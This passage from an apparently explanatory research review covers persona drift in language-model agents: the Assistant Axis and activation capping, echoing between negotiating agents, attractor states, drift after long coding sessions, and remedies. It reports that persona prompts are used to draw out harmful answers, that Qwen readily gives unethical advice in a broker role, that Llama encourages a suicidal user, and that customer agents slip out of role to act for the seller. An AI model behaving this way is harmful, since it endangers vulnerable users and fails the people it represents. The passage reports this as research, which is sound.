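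The cause was a software fault. The system sent the persona when a session began but left it out when the session resumed, although the conversation history was still there. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of 20 in which every turn included the persona. Sessions failed no more often after fifteen heartbeats than after one. When Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with human conversation that often referred to the persona, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. The history could therefore sustain the persona for a while, but not reliably.

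Telling the agent that it was mistaken restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 failed sessions, but the persona usually did not return. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 when the persona was in the system prompt. The other 17 recovered agents identified themselves as Claude, sometimes adding that Paul was the bot's name. These counts use categories that Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. Here, unlike with the simulated students, the behaviour looked right and a direct question revealed the change, so a thorough test needs to both observe behaviour and ask directly. The study covers only one model and one agent system.

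### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, using five prompts per role. They kept the answers that were in character and averaged their activations to get one vector per role. They then did the same for the model as itself and subtracted:

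Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average over all the roles

A reply's position on this axis is how far its activations point in that direction. The default assistant lies almost at one extreme, with consultants and reviewers near the same end and bards and ghosts near the other. The axis seems to build on something models learn before developers train them as assistants, because pushing a base model, which lacks that training, along the axis made it describe itself more often as someone like a therapist or consultant.

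Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in which the models had no assigned persona. Help with coding and writing kept the models near the assistant's end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about whether the AI was conscious, moved them away from it. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on a gradual build-up over the conversation.

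Ordinary requests can draw a model out of its assigned role and back towards its usual assistant role. In one conversation, Qwen played an insider-trading information broker and at first readily gave unethical advice. After several requests for explanations and practical tips, its activations had returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. The same effect may explain why the fictional characters faded faster when users asked for recipes.

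To stop the default assistant from drifting, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move away from it. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations h at several layers:

h ← h + max(τ − h·v, 0) × v

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and a reply is at 3, the method adds 2 along the axis. It leaves a reply at 7 unchanged. On prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful answers, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. In a simulated conversation with a suicidal user, the original Llama encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

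All three models are fairly old and did not use step-by-step reasoning. The cap has so far been used only in research, and it requires access to a model's activations, which users of closed models don't have.

### Do agents copy their partners?

Li and colleagues also checked whether each agent picked up its partner's persona, for example by asking the French-speaking agent the question meant for its happy partner. Over eight rounds, agents increasingly gave the answers expected of their partners. They still drifted from their own personas when the partner had none, so copying was not the only cause.

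*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) tested a more practical setting, in which customer and seller agents negotiated over hotel rooms, cars and supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. In one, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Agents slipped out of role in 5 to 70% of conversations, depending on the model, and began to do so at turn 7 or 8 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates (64 to 73% across the three settings) and GPT-5 some of the lowest (2 to 10%). Reasoning before answering lowered the average rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.8%. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal, so a developer who counted only completed deals could miss the problem.

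An agent that echoes its partner may sometimes be returning to its default character as a helpful assistant rather than copying the partner. Customers switched roles much more often than sellers did, and a hotel clerk who offers options already acts much like a helpful assistant, so a customer's agent that starts making such offers could be doing either. Pairing the customer with someone unlike an assistant, such as a rude private seller, would help separate the two explanations.

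The software can also cause part of the problem. Chat models usually receive past messages labelled as either the user's or the assistant's. When two agents talk, each should see its own messages labelled as the assistant's and its partner's as the user's. If both get the same transcript with fixed labels, an agent can mistake its partner's messages for its own. Luo and Laban's system records who wrote each message and relabels the history for each agent. Human raters found echoing in 9 to 82% of conversations with an ordinary shared transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none after relabelling. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent its own version of the history, so labelling probably doesn't explain all of their results.

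### Attractor states

A conversation between agents can settle into a style that depends more on the models than on the topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the text vectors of its final messages fell in a characteristic region, which they call an attractor. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself. These attractors also appeared when neither agent had a side to defend, so the assigned roles did not create them.

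Ko and Geiping then paired different models and measured how much closer their final messages were:

contraction = 1 − (distance when they debate each other / distance when each debates itself)

The average over 17 pairings was 23.6%, ranging from about −1% to 68%. The influence was often uneven. Claude Haiku moved an average of 27% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Nemotron moved 59%. Haiku's partners also began to comment on the conversation more. GPT-4.1 nano appeared the most easily influenced, at 67%, but it was in only one pairing. The models also moved a long way in directions that did not lead towards their partner, so copying explains only part of the change.

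Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT agents that were supposed to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok kept an extreme position throughout. A developer who wants two agents to keep disagreeing therefore has to choose the models as well as the personas.

### Drift during long tasks

The default assistant can also change its manner during a long task. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models snapshots of a real coding session with 9,643 agent steps, then asked them questions such as what their favourite programming language was. They asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length. An LLM judge rated from 0 to 3 how well the answers fitted a standard assistant. On the five questions about coding, 17 of the models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after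 the meaningless text. A typical change was to answer "Python" instead of denying any preference.

The drift appeared early and did not steadily increase. It also persisted after compaction, in which the software summarises a session to save space. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average change was only −0.03. Since the meaningless text was equally long, length alone can't explain the difference. But all 23 models read a session that Claude had written, so most of the results show a model adopting another model's manner rather than drifting during its own work.

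The size of the effect is uncertain. Over all 57 sessions, the average drop was 0.165 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but almost zero when the ratings of a Claude and a GPT judge were combined. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 changed a lot (1.20), GPT-6 hardly at all, and Fable 5.1 was in between. It is also debatable whether naming a favourite language is a fault. A more practical problem was that, after the session, the four Anthropic models in this part of the study more often broke a rule to reply with a single command and no explanation. Newer models often followed such rules almost perfectly.

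### Cultural personas in conversation

Few of these experiments used cultural profiles. *Simulating Multipersona Cultural Interaction* had personas based on census data talk to one another. The personas reproduced their background information well, but they also invented facts, drifted during the exchange and were unstable across languages. These failures resemble those of the agents that claimed another nationality in group discussions.

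A cultural profile may fade faster than a role such as "buyer". Almost every message in a negotiation over pumps reminds an agent that it is buying something, but few give it a reason to think about Japan. Fictional characters faded faster during practical requests, which supports this guess, though none of the experiments compared the two kinds of persona.

### Remedies and their costs

The table compares the main remedies. The percentages measure different things, so they don't form a ranking.

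| Remedy | Tested by | Effect | Cost or limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-sentence reminder | Leins and colleagues | Drift 22–27% slower | Little extra text |
| Repeating the whole persona | Leins and colleagues | Drift 35–38% slower | More text to process |
| Instructions aimed at the missing behaviour | Leins and colleagues | Drift 87% slower | Needs judges and a monitoring model |
| Stating the role in every reply | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Echoing down to about 9% | Not tested on Gemini models |
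| Relabelling the history for each agent | Luo and Laban | No echoing found by people | Reduces other drift only slightly |
| A short anchoring exchange | Ding and colleagues | Assistant's manner almost fully restored | Restores only the default assistant |
| Split-softmax | Li and colleagues | At least as good as repeating the prompt | Lowers MMLU scores; needs access to the model |
| Activation capping | Lu and colleagues | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies | Needs access to the model |

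Leins and colleagues also tested when to send reminders. Some agents received them after messages 8, 16 and 24, and others only when their symptom score had moved by more than about four points. Waiting for drift had no overall advantage and usually led to more reminders, perhaps because the agent had already drifted by the time the system reacted. Reminders can also interrupt a conversation. When Shekkizhar and colleagues refreshed the agents' identities at regular intervals, the exchanges became disordered.

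The 87% result is impressive, but the test favoured the method. A monitoring model saw which of the 18 symptoms the judges had scored too low or too high, and told the agent how to correct them. The same judges then scored the next messages on the same symptoms. Part of the gain could therefore come from correcting the agent on exactly what was tested, and a different measure of the student's behaviour might show a smaller gain. Even with this method, the average score fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

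The 9% figure also makes it hard to judge how much stating the role helps. Shekkizhar and colleagues could not test this change on the Gemini 2.5 models for technical reasons, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had echoed the most. A fair comparison would use only the earlier rates of the GPT and Claude models, which were generally lower.

Relabelling is probably the first thing to check, because it needs no extra model calls or access to the model. It reduced gradual drift much less than it reduced echoing, by only 0.006 to 0.042 on Luo and Laban's measure. The smallest reduction, for one model's answers about its motivation, could be due to chance.

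The anchoring exchange of about 78 tokens has a weakness similar to that of the coached students. It states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and the model is then tested with questions about its preferences. The exchange also includes an example of a correctly formatted command. On other formatting rules, it helped no more than a placebo exchange that didn't mention the assistant's identity.

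### Does a more stable assistant make other roles harder to play?

Some of these methods would clearly interfere with a persona. An agent that has just read that it is an AI without preferences has little basis for playing a character such as Keiko Mori. Activation capping could interfere more subtly. Lu and colleagues set the limit near the default assistant's average position, and most roles lie further from the assistant than that, so the cap would pull many harmless characters toward the assistant along with the harmful ones.

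Pushing models away from the assistant made them take on roles more fully. In the role of an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after such a push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A cap might therefore make such a character less complete. The capped Qwen still played the information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. The four ability tests did not include role-play, so they can't show how much a cap would weaken a harmless persona.

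The effect of capping would probably depend on the role. Teachers, interpreters, and calm or patient characters are close to the default assistant, while fools, pirates, narcissists, and impulsive or petty characters are far from it. Capping might change an agent playing a nurse very little, but it could make one playing a headstrong buyer too reasonable.

A well-trained assistant can still hold an assigned role. Claude Opus 4.5 consistently answered as Paul when every turn included the persona, though it went back to being Claude without it. A developer could also try to stabilise the assigned role, for example by keeping the activations close to the buyer's vector, but Lu and colleagues tested their cap only on the default assistant.
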